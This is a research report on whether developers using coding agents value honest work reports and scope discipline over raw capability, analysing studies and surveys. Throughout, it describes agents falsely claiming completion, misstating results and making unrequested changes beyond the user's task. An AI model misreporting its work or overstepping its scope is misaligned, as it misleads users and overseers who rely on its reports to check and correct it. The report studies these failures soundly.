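# Do coding-agent users value honest reporting over raw capability?

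## What honest reporting is, and how its value to users can be measured

A coding agent, such as Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI or Cursor, is an AI system that carries out software tasks by editing files and running commands with limited supervision. A developer asks it in ordinary language to do something, such as fix a bug or add a feature. When the agent stops working, it writes a work report, which is its account to the user of what it did, checked and achieved. Work reports are often wrong, and the most common error is a false claim of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports it sampled.

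Companies that sell coding agents compete on speed, price and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They also have a commercial reason to make their agents report truthfully if users and buyers reward honesty. To find out whether they do, one first has to know what users see of an agent's work and what counts as an honest report.

### What happens in one session

Anthropic's official guide, *How Claude Code works*, describes an agent that gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, repeating these three phases until the task is complete. Given the request "fix the failing tests", it might run the test suite, read the error output, search for and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. A longer task can take dozens of these actions. At the end, the agent "hands back something it believes works", according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*.

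Users direct little of the agent's work in detail. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, each made up of one prompt and the work that followed it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

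Many users do not approve the individual steps either. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people watch for that long.

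In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report a similar pattern from interviews with 17 developers who used agents at least weekly, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent work and usually reviewed the result afterwards. To save time, many skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed the agent had done what its plan described. Among the exceptions was a developer who read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews date from the summer of 2025 and concerned fairly small tasks, so they probably understate how much users now have to accept without checking.

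Checking time is the time a user spends finding out whether the agent's work is as reported. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard two reasons why it is long: developers take longer to understand code they did not write, and after each correction they feel obliged to review everything again because the agent may have changed something elsewhere. The amount of code also adds to checking time. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At that rate a user can hardly read every line closely, so the work report becomes the main source on what has changed, both for the user and for any later agent that resumes the task from written notes.

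### Honest reporting, scope discipline and capability

Honest reporting means claiming no more about the work than the agent's session log supports, and stating what failed or was not checked. The log contains the commands, their output and the edits to files. A false success claim is a statement that work is done, tested or working when the log does not show it. Both definitions compare a report with the log, so they apply whether or not software can intend to deceive.

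Requiring agents to state failures and gaps matters as much as banning unsupported claims, because without that requirement an agent could score perfectly by reporting almost nothing. In their advice on training, Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favors omission. They also warn that withdrawing a whole claim because one part is wrong leaves real progress unreported.

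Scope discipline means doing only what the user asked, within the limits the user set. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures that developers objected to in 20,574 recorded sessions, and distinguishes two breaches of scope discipline. The agent may go beyond the request, for instance by treating a question about the code as permission to change it, or it may break an explicit rule. The paper classifies both separately from faulty code and inaccurate self-reporting.

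Capability is how often the agent's work meets the request, and how hard a task it can handle. Capability can vary independently of honesty and scope discipline, as a few cases show.

A truthful report can help the user even when the task fails. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up only against a stand-in for the real program. It then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. The researchers drafted what the agent should have reported, which was that the isolated test passed in 19 milliseconds and that start-up in the real program still had to be checked. The plugin would still have been broken, but the user would have known what to test next.

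A report can also misdescribe a finished task. Another agent created and saved four new to-do files, then reported that the list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10. Such errors can be more serious. A third agent really did pass 225 tests, but it sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Anyone who judged that report by the test results would have accepted it.

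A working fix can also bring unrequested changes. Tang and colleagues describe a user who wanted a minimal database change, to let one column hold empty values, and an agent that expanded it into a full migration workflow. If the workflow ran correctly and the report listed every file in it, the agent would have been capable and honest, but the user would still have had unwanted code to read, maintain or remove.

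### Stated and revealed preference

Evidence about what users want comes in two forms. A stated preference is what people say they want, in a survey or a complaint. A revealed preference is what people show they want through their choices, such as what they buy, keep using or leave.

Almost anyone will say that a truthful agent is better than an untruthful one, so asking them is of little use unless the question also covers how much speed or success they would give up for honesty. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that a questionnaire also cannot capture the critical situation in which a person has actually become vulnerable to the tool's mistakes. Complaints come closer to such situations, but only people who notice a problem complain, so false success claims that nobody uncovers are not counted.

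Choices are stronger evidence because the chooser gives something up to make them, but they also have many causes. Baltes and colleagues list time pressure, money and a lack of alternatives among the things that drive behavior, and in many firms the employer picks the tool. They also describe incentives peculiar to software. Bugs and security holes tend to surface late, and the burden often falls on a reviewer, a security team or the software's users. The developer who accepted the code earns credit for finished tickets and may have left the company before the trouble starts. That developer's choice of agent is therefore weak evidence of how much the failures harm everyone else.

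### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the research on these matters uses the word "trust", often loosely. Baltes and colleagues examined 58 recent software engineering articles that mention trust and found a definition in only three. Some research from companies that sell coding assistants has used the rate at which developers accept suggestions as a measure of trust.

Philosophy and psychology distinguish trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude toward a tool. Reliance is a behavior, such as merging the code or skipping the check. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) makes much the same distinction and defines trustworthiness as the properties that justify reliance. Honest reporting is one such property.

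A developer facing a deadline may rely on an agent without trusting it. Baltes and colleagues describe a subtler version that they call "trust laundering", in which developers with little trust in the AI's output accept it because they are confident that the team's tests and reviews will catch any error. Developers accept the code in both cases, so a count of accepted code doesn't measure whether they trust the agent.

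Trust can also change without any change in the tool. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, first in a single class and then in a ten-day project. They measured trust by questionnaire and excluded acceptance rates because acceptance is a behavior. Average trust rose over the study, even as the students concluded that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work by hand. In the model of trust that the researchers use, users can't directly observe the attributes that make a tool trustworthy, so they infer them from cues, mainly the output. A work report is one such cue, but a weak one, because a false "done" looks the same as a true one.

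### An invented example with two agents

An invented example shows how much this matters for interpreting people's choices. Suppose a working result is worth 60 minutes to a user, an unnoticed failure wastes 120 minutes, and a noticed failure wastes none. Checking a result takes 15 minutes and always reveals whether it works. Agent A succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports "done", while Agent B succeeds on 70% and reports truthfully.

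| Value per task, in minutes | User believes every report | User checks every "done" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 80% success, always "done" | 24 | 33 |
| Agent B: 70% success, truthful | 42 | 31.5 |

A is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes per task if the user never checks its work and 0.8 × 60 − 15 = 33 minutes if the user checks every task, so a sensible user of A checks. B is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 minutes per task to a user who believes its reports. If the user checks each "done" from B anyway, the checks take 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 minutes per task and reduce B's value to 31.5 minutes.

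A user who knows that B is honest therefore gains 9 minutes per task by choosing it, despite its lower success rate. A would have to succeed on 90% of tasks to match B. Even if B reported a quarter of its failures as successes, believing its reports would still be worth 33 minutes, as much as using A and checking its work.

The value of honest reporting depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. If a check takes *c* minutes, A is worth 48 − *c* minutes to a user who checks, and B is worth 42 to a user who believes it, so B is the better choice only when a check takes more than 6 minutes. When a glance at a web page is enough, the more capable agent is better and its false reports do little harm. Honesty is worth a good deal when the user would have to read unfamiliar code or restage a deployment.

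Suppose a user cannot tell that B is honest. For a careful user who checks both agents' work, A comes out ahead, 33 minutes to 31.5. To a credulous user, A appears to finish every task while B admits failure on three in ten, so A looks even better until the user discovers the hidden failures. Both users pick A and so seem to an outside observer to prefer capability to honesty, although both would have been better off with B if they had known its reports were true.

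Users can gain that knowledge through experience. Over twenty tasks, a user who checked everything would find about four false claims from A and none from B, and could then stop checking B. A user who never checks learns much more slowly, from whatever breaks later.

The example changes again when someone else loses time to the failures. If the person choosing bears less than 30 of the 120 minutes that an unnoticed failure takes up, unchecked A is worth more than 42 minutes to that person, who will pick it even knowing that B is honest. This is the chooser's genuine preference, but the colleagues who clean up might well have chosen differently.

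### Two questions to put to every case

The first question is whether users knew how honest the product was, either from their own checks, published tests or press reports. If they did not know, a product's success despite false reports could equally mean that users did not care about honesty or that they cared but could not tell the reports were false.

A rise in sales after a more honest release of a coding agent may have nothing to do with honesty, because a new version usually brings a different underlying model and often a new price, speed or interface. Tang and colleagues caution that trends over time in their own data are entangled with changes in model capability and in the kinds of tools people used.

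Claude Code's approval settings are a small example of the same difficulty. When Anthropic measured how often users let the agent run without approving its steps, the product asked for approval of each action by default. According to the Anthropic guide, interactive sessions in recent versions start in a different mode, in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. More sessions will now run without manual approval, even if users trust the agent no more than before.

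## The Stack Overflow surveys: trust in AI tools and use of them

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and has asked them about AI tools since 2023. People often cite its results as evidence that developers use AI more each year but trust it less. The survey's questions and respondents have both changed, and both affect whether developers' continued use of tools they distrust shows that they care little about honesty.

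### Who answers the survey

Anyone can take the survey. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Frequent visitors are therefore more likely to see it, and the respondents are not a random sample of developers.

The sample has also shrunk, from about 90,000 responses in 2023 (TechRepublic, *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*) to 49,009 in 2025 (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026) and 30,903 in 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026), 64% of respondents report visiting the site less often for simple questions. If the developers who rely most on AI have stopped visiting altogether, the survey increasingly misses them.

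Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells companies a knowledge base for their AI systems and licenses its users' answers as data to improve AI. In the press release *Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), the chief executive offers "a trusted human intelligence layer" as the remedy for low trust. However, the company publishes its full tables, which are more reliable than its headlines.

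### The 2026 results

Antipov (2026) reports in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* that the latest survey ran from June 23 to August 5, 2026. About 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool, and 66% used coding assistants or agents. Of those who used assistants or agents, 73% did so daily.

Stack Overflow asked how much respondents trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 people chose one of six answers.

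| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Nearly half of the respondents said their trust depends on how easily they can check the result. The true share may be higher, because the answers overlap and each person could pick only one. For example, someone who uses AI only for low-risk tasks may well check the results too.

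Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures come from different questions. Through 2025, the survey asked about trust in the accuracy of the output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A developer who checked everything because the tool was often wrong would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, the same developer could choose "when I can easily verify" and be counted as trusting the output, while actually relying on the check.

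The tasks people give to AI fit the same pattern. According to Stack Overflow, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers are using. A developer can find a mistake in familiar code fairly quickly, whereas a mistake in a live system may do harm before anyone notices it. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the training and consulting firm Ardan Labs, points out that programming tasks often come with clear feedback, because code either compiles or does not and tests can be run. AI may also be better at writing and debugging code than at running live systems, and the survey cannot separate this explanation from the ease of catching mistakes.

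One survey question relates fairly closely to honest reporting. Some 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important that AI cite sources in its technical answers, and 52% said it was very important. Citations, like test logs, let readers check claims. But the question did not measure what respondents would give up for citations.

### What happened to trust between 2023 and 2025

The earlier surveys used much the same wording from year to year and form the usual evidence for falling trust.

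| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Use them or plan to | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Who answered the trust question | Users and people planning to use AI | Users | Nearly everyone |

Stack Overflow published two different figures for trust in 2025. The results page, Stack Overflow (2025), gives 33%, which combines the 3.1% who highly trusted the accuracy of AI output with the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. The company's announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), describes a fall from 40% to 29%. Those numbers match the "somewhat trust" answers alone, which were 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025. The better comparison is the combined total, which fell from 43% to 33%. Distrust rose from about 30% to 46%.

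Much of this change may come from a difference in who answered. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered the trust question, almost exactly the number who said they used AI tools. The 2025 trust question received 33,244 answers, nearly as many as the question about AI use, and more than a fifth of the people who answered the question about use did not use AI. The 2025 trust figure therefore includes many non-users.

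The 2025 figure can be roughly corrected to cover only people who use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI that year. Daily users made up 47% of respondents and weekly users 18%, so together they account for about 28 points of the 33% of all respondents who trusted AI. The rest must come from occasional users and non-users. If all of it came from occasional users, 42% of AI users trusted the tools' accuracy in 2025, and if none of it did, 36%. Trust among users therefore fell by between one and seven points from 43% in 2024, rather than by ten.

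The reported fall in favorable views of AI tools, from 72% to 60%, has the same flaw, because apparently only people who used AI or planned to use it answered in 2024. Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, reports that 88% of daily users still viewed the tools favorably in 2025.

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) offers another explanation for part of the drop in trust: the 2025 survey added a neutral answer. But the 2024 results already list 26.6% of respondents as neither trusting nor distrusting AI. A change in the mix of respondents' countries could matter more, because trust ranged from 22% in Germany to 56% in India among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025.

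### Complaints about AI tools and concerns about agents

In 2025 the survey also asked which problems people had met when using AI tools. The most common, at 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", followed at 45% by the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code. (The company's announcement attaches the 45% to the wrong complaint.)

An almost-right solution is a failure of capability, but how much time it wastes depends partly on how the agent reports its work. If the agent says that three of four cases work and the fourth still fails, the developer knows where to look, but if it says only that the feature is finished, the developer has to find the fault first. The survey did not cover what the tools had reported, so the 66% figure does not show how often they falsely claimed success.

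In the survey, 87% of respondents, including many who had never used an agent, agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide. "Information" could include work reports, though respondents may equally have been thinking of code or technical answers. Among agent users, 69% agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only 38% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code, so some evidently became more productive without getting better code.

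In April 2026, Stack Overflow ran a smaller follow-up survey, *Agents on a leash* (2026), with 1,100 respondents. It found that 59% used agents at work, compared with 31% in the 2025 survey, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Stack Overflow recruited respondents through an open invitation on its blog to a survey about agents, which probably attracted people interested in them, so the true increase may have been smaller.

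The share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were worried about accuracy fell from 57% to 47% as use grew, although accuracy and security remained the two leading concerns. Among respondents, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

The 60% is one of the more useful figures in these surveys because it concerns something people do. Approving changes takes time, so users who do it presumably want protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions. This is modest evidence that users value agents that stay within scope. Some respondents may only have been following company policy or leaving a default setting alone. People may also describe stricter habits in a survey than they follow day to day, since Anthropic's records show that experienced Claude Code users often skip manual approval.

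### Reasons to adopt or reject a tool

The 2024 survey asked users of AI tools which benefits they most hoped to get. Productivity came first at 81%, then faster learning at 62% and greater efficiency at 59%. Only 30% chose better accuracy in coding. This is the clearest sign in the survey series that developers turn to AI for speed, but the options didn't include truthful reporting or knowing when the tool has failed.

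In its *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), Stack Overflow asked respondents what leads them to endorse or reject a technology in general. They ranked a "reputation for quality" and a "robust and complete API" (the interface through which other programs use a product) far above AI integration as reasons to endorse one. The top reasons to reject one were security or privacy concerns, a prohibitive price and better alternatives, while a lack of AI features came ninth out of ten.

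The listed reasons for rejecting a technology did not include honesty. A developer who had dropped a coding agent over false reports would have had to choose poor usability, wasted time, ethical concerns or "other". Security and privacy did rank above price, which suggests that developers will reject a capable product because of its risks.

### Other surveys

Surveys of other groups also find both distrust and heavy use. In 2025, the team behind Solidity, a programming language for contracts that run on a blockchain, surveyed its users. It found that 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output. The share expressing distrust was almost the same as in the Stack Overflow survey, though one might expect more distrust among Solidity users because errors in these contracts can be expensive. The team sells no AI tool, so its result is a useful comparison.

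DORA, a research program at Google, which sells AI coding tools, found that developers who trust AI more also use it more, both inside Google and elsewhere. Stack Overflow's daily users likewise trust the tools more than its weekly users do. Use and trust therefore go together when developers are compared with each other, even though the yearly averages for the two moved in opposite directions. Trust may lead people to use the tools, or practice with the tools may teach people when to trust them.

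Checking AI output is also common. In February 2026, Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users about learning, using a questionnaire designed with OpenAI. Only 1% used AI as their sole resource, and many combined it with technical documentation or online forums. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) describes a similar practice at work, where agents rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but developers still rely on manual checks to decide what reaches production.

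### Does rising use with falling trust mean that users do not care about honesty?

Use of AI rose by about 17 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Out of every 100 respondents, about 27 used AI and trusted its accuracy in 2024, and between 28 and 33 did in 2025, with the correction above. The number who used AI without trusting it rose from about 35 to between 46 and 50. Most of the growth therefore came from people who were neutral or distrustful, though the number of trusting users did not fall.

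In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argues that AI is "already widely used, but it is not yet widely trusted", and that this gap affects how quickly its use can expand. On this view, users are not indifferent to trust, because distrust limits what they hand over to the tools. The 2026 survey answers on easy verification and production systems support this view, although Chandrasekar's company would profit from demand for trusted information.

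The argument for indifference also treats accuracy and honesty as the same thing. Of the two invented agents in the previous section, A succeeds more often but B reports truthfully. The 2025 trust question was about the accuracy of the output, so a user could reasonably have rated A higher, even though only B's reports deserve belief. Stack Overflow analyst Erin Yepis told Shein that developers hesitate to adopt AI tools because the tools often fail at complex real-world tasks, which is a complaint about capability.

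People may still use a tool they distrust if its mistakes are easy to catch. A user can check all of agent A's work, believe none of its reports and still benefit from using it. Continued use shows that the tool is worth the effort of checking its work, but the user might still choose a tool that needed less checking.

Some developers have little say in whether they use AI tools. In the April 2026 follow-up, 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, and Stack Overflow concluded that executive sponsorship was shaping which tools companies adopt. Other employers restrict use. In 2025, 28% of respondents agreed that their company's rules did not allow them to use agents. The published results do not separate people who chose AI from people whose employer required it, so they do not show how much of the growth reflects developers' own preferences.

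The surveys also don't compare trust across products. A developer who thinks that all coding agents misreport their work can only choose between using one of them and using none. That developer could care a good deal about honesty and still use an agent rather than give up AI altogether. Some people do stop using agents. In LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025), Andrey Korchak, a longtime chief technology officer, describes developers who try an agent and may abandon it after it damages the architecture, "changes something it shouldn't" or writes bad code. Only one of those three complaints is about the agent going beyond its task, and none is about false reports.

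The surveys therefore give no good reason to think users are indifferent to honesty, but they also contain little direct evidence that users want it. The habit of checking may even make users want it less, because developers who check everything benefit from a more honest agent only once they know enough about its honesty to stop checking.

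## A 2026 survey of 203 agent users: their complaints and wishes

The Stack Overflow surveys asked developers how much they trust AI output, but asked little about what agents tell users about the agents' own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how often agents claimed to be finished when they were not, whether agents were worth their cost, and what would make users willing to give them more autonomy.

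### Who took part

Researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma collected answers over five weeks in August and September 2026. They first recruited through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. They then used Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, to reach developers outside North America. Participants in both groups could receive $6.

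The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions. They first removed 122, including 43 duplicates, 38 incomplete forms, 27 that failed attention checks and 5 from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. Next they removed 251 completed in less than 13 minutes, about half the typical time in the pilot. A manual review removed seven more, one of which contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". Of the remaining 203 respondents, 124 came from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific.

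The 13-minute limit matters most because it removed two-thirds of the social media and referral responses that had passed the earlier checks, probably including some from honest people who worked quickly. It removed no Prolific responses. When the researchers analyzed the two groups separately, the main results pointed in the same direction in both, so the limit is unlikely to have caused them.

About 64% of respondents lived in the United States, half used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. About 91% used at least two agents, so most could compare products. The survey included only current users, so any developers who had given up agents because of false reports could not take part. It may therefore understate how much such reports matter.

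### False claims of completion and unrequested changes

In the survey, 41% of respondents said that agents often claimed work was complete when parts of it were missing or broken. The same share said they often got over-engineered solutions, and 39% often got output that looked plausible but was wrong. Among these active users, false completion was therefore about as common a complaint as the main problems with the code itself.

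The 41% is a share of people, so it can't be compared with the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. Because it is based on complaints, it also leaves out false reports that users didn't notice.

Respondents also commonly complained that agents changed more than they had requested, and 51% gave this as a reason for stepping in while an agent is working. More said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Fewer said they do so because the agent is about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

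Of the people who stepped in because of unrequested changes, 59% wanted the agent to check with them before departing from the original plan, compared with 34% of other respondents. When reviewing work, 57% paid more attention to whether a proposed change was unnecessarily large or complex if AI had written much of it.

### Whether these problems make agents worth less to users

Despite these problems, 76% of respondents agreed that agents justified their monetary cost. Since 41% often encountered false completion, at least about 17% of respondents must have encountered it often and still thought agents were worth the money. Many users evidently tolerate false reports because agents help them in other ways, as 83% said agents reduced their workload.

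Users can tolerate a problem and still mind it. Wu and colleagues compared how often respondents met each of 12 problems with how strongly they agreed that agents were worth their cost. For 11 of the 12, people who met the problem more often tended to agree less. The correlation for plausible but incorrect output was −0.261, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that the two rankings run in exactly opposite order. This is modest and corresponds to about 7% of the variation in how people ranked agents' worth.

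The paper does not name the one problem that showed no such relationship, so false completion may not be among the 11 that did. Even if it is, the result would not isolate the effect of dishonesty, because an agent that claims completion while parts are broken has both failed at the task and misreported the failure. A user could think less of it for either reason. Separating the two would require a comparison with agents that leave work unfinished and admit it. Dissatisfied users may also remember more problems of every kind, which would produce a similar pattern.

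One result is evidence against the idea that users value agents less when checking takes more effort. Respondents rated how mentally demanding they found ten supervision activities. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding for 59%, and 57% said the same of being unsure whether the output was correct and complete. Honest reports would reduce that uncertainty. But only one of the ten activities showed a link between finding it more demanding and thinking agents less worth their cost. Users may judge value for money mainly by the results they get and regard checking as part of the job. Or the people with the hardest checking may also give agents the most valuable work, so the two effects cancel out.

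Respondents' answers suggest that they choose models for capability. Of those surveyed, 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 59% said they matched it to specific capabilities. The paper gives no figure for people who choose a model because they can believe its reports.

Honesty may still affect users' choices even when they don't call it honesty. When respondents decided to work without an agent, 38% did so because guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. False reports add to that effort. Some users can't choose to work without an agent, though. One respondent complained that AI was adding more work than it saved, then wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

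### What would earn an agent more autonomy

Respondents could answer two optional questions in their own words: what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and, at the end of the questionnaire, what one thing they would fix or add. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, and one answer could belong to several.

| Category | What it contains | To grant more autonomy (175 answers) | One thing to fix or add (97 answers) |
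|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Correct results that suit the project, self-checking by the agent, memory of the project's context | 66% | 60% |
| Observable | Showing what it does and why, asking instead of guessing, communicating candidly | 35% | 13% |
| Bounded | Permissions and approval points, security safeguards, protection of sensitive data | 34% | 11% |
| Reversible | Ways to limit or undo mistakes, such as rollback | 19% | 8% |

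The "observable" category covers more than candid communication, and the paper does not break it down. At most 35% of the answers about autonomy were therefore requests for candor, and the true share could be much lower. Some respondents in this category wanted features that would make candor less necessary. One asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log", which would let a user check what the agent had done without relying on its report.

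On the other hand, some of the demand for honest reporting probably falls under "reliable", which includes the agent checking its own work. An agent that runs the tests before writing its report is less likely to claim a success it has not verified. One respondent wanted the agent both to test its work and to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". Neither category alone therefore gives the share of people who wanted honest reports, and adding the two would overstate it.

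People mentioned reliability almost equally often in answer to both questions, but mentioned each of the other categories less than half as often when they named one improvement. The pattern was similar among the 90 people who answered both questions, so it does not come from different people answering each one. In that group, observability fell from 28% to 14% and limits from 32% to 12%, while reliability went only from 64% to 61%.

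Part of the explanation is that people mentioned fewer things when asked for a single improvement. Their answers touched on 0.9 categories on average, compared with 1.5 for the question about autonomy. But if mentions of every category had fallen in proportion, reliability's share would have stayed at 43%, and it rose to 64%. Most people asked for better work when they could name only one improvement. Of the survey's questions, this one comes closest to making users choose between honesty and capability, and capability came out well ahead.

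Users' answers also depend on what the question asks about. Someone watching an agent can correct it as it goes, so the most useful improvement may well be better work. But when users imagine leaving it alone, they have to think about how they would learn of a failure. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily create "a large, silent failure". In the invented example of agents A and B, the honest agent was the better choice only for a user who relied on its reports and stopped checking. The survey answers about autonomy fit this reasoning, since users ask for openness and limits more often when they consider supervising less. If the reasoning is right, their interest in honest reports should grow as they delegate longer tasks, although a one-time survey cannot confirm this.

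### Careful code review and quick approvals

Users are not always as careful as their answers about limits and openness suggest. About half of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of this group often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. The share among other respondents was 67%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

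Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of people who often approved them without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

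Users who approve requests quickly may still sincerely want limits. A quick approval can be sensible if the action is familiar or easy to reverse, and many users may want limits that work without constant attention. One respondent wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Such a user would value an agent that keeps to its task, but might never read its permission requests carefully. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how much users care about scope.

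Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what agents did, so few have the records they would need to check an agent's account of its actions. Half agreed that, because rewriting would take too long, they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, which leaves them dependent on the agent's report.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found similar habits in a different sample. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, more than half of whom worked in Sweden or Brazil. In the survey, 63% doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking, and 74% reviewed agents' changes by hand. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working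 faster.

In the same survey, about 57% were more likely to grant an agent permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation. More were willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82%) or had clearly limited access (81%). Reputation covers more than honesty, and isolation and limited access both limit the damage an agent can do even if its reports are false. Still, one interviewee described stepping in whenever an agent claimed to have done something but did not show the changes.

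### What Microsoft developers wanted and accepted

Microsoft developers have described in more detail the limits they would put on AI. Two papers present their answers, one based on 860 developers and the other on 448. Both appear to use the same survey, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Each reports 8,000 invitations, 1,193 replies and identical exclusions that leave 860 people. The smaller sample excludes another 412 people whose written answers had no substance.

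The survey dates from July 2025, when agents were much less capable. Microsoft developers took part in a follow-up in August 2026, but *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) uses it to study what they can now do because of AI, rather than the limits they want.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) examined how much autonomy the 448 developers would allow AI. They sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks into five levels, from no AI involvement to full automation. The median answer was the middle level, where AI produces the work but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. About 74% of answers were at or below that level. In another 10%, developers would let AI proceed unless they stopped it, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

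The reasons for these limits often had little to do with whether AI reports truthfully. Developers gave AI less autonomy over tasks they identified with. One did not want it to write all the code because "I enjoy coding". Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, and one said of code review, "marking my approval puts my name on it". A more honest agent would make approval easier and safer, but these developers would still want to do work they enjoy and keep responsibility for the result.

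Demanding tasks had the opposite effect, making developers more willing to let AI decide without their approval. Honest reporting would be especially useful in these cases, because a busy developer has less time to discover a false report.

The autonomy people accept in principle can also differ from what they allow at work. In the Microsoft answers, preferences clearly varied by type of task, and for design, planning and work with people, the median developer wanted only suggestions. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people actually gave their agents, and found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation and differences between activities only 2%. They suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task, and that many agents make this more likely by applying one permission setting to a whole session or project.

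The other paper, *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), uses developers' written answers to identify 22 AI systems they wanted and the conditions they set for them. Four conditions recurred: the AI should stay within a stated area of authority, have access only to what it needs, show the sources of its output, and make clear when evidence is missing or its confidence is low. The first two concern scope discipline, and the other two come close to honest reporting.

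About half of the 353 people who wrote substantive answers about development work wanted help with overdue maintenance of old code, in changes small enough to review. One feared that if the AI didn't consult them, "next thing I know there are new classes and new files". For testing, a developer wanted a report with screenshots "proving that the AI actually did what it claims". Another wanted an AI reviewer to list what it had checked in a change and how confident it was, so that human reviewers could concentrate on the rest. Meeting these requests would make false success claims much easier to catch.

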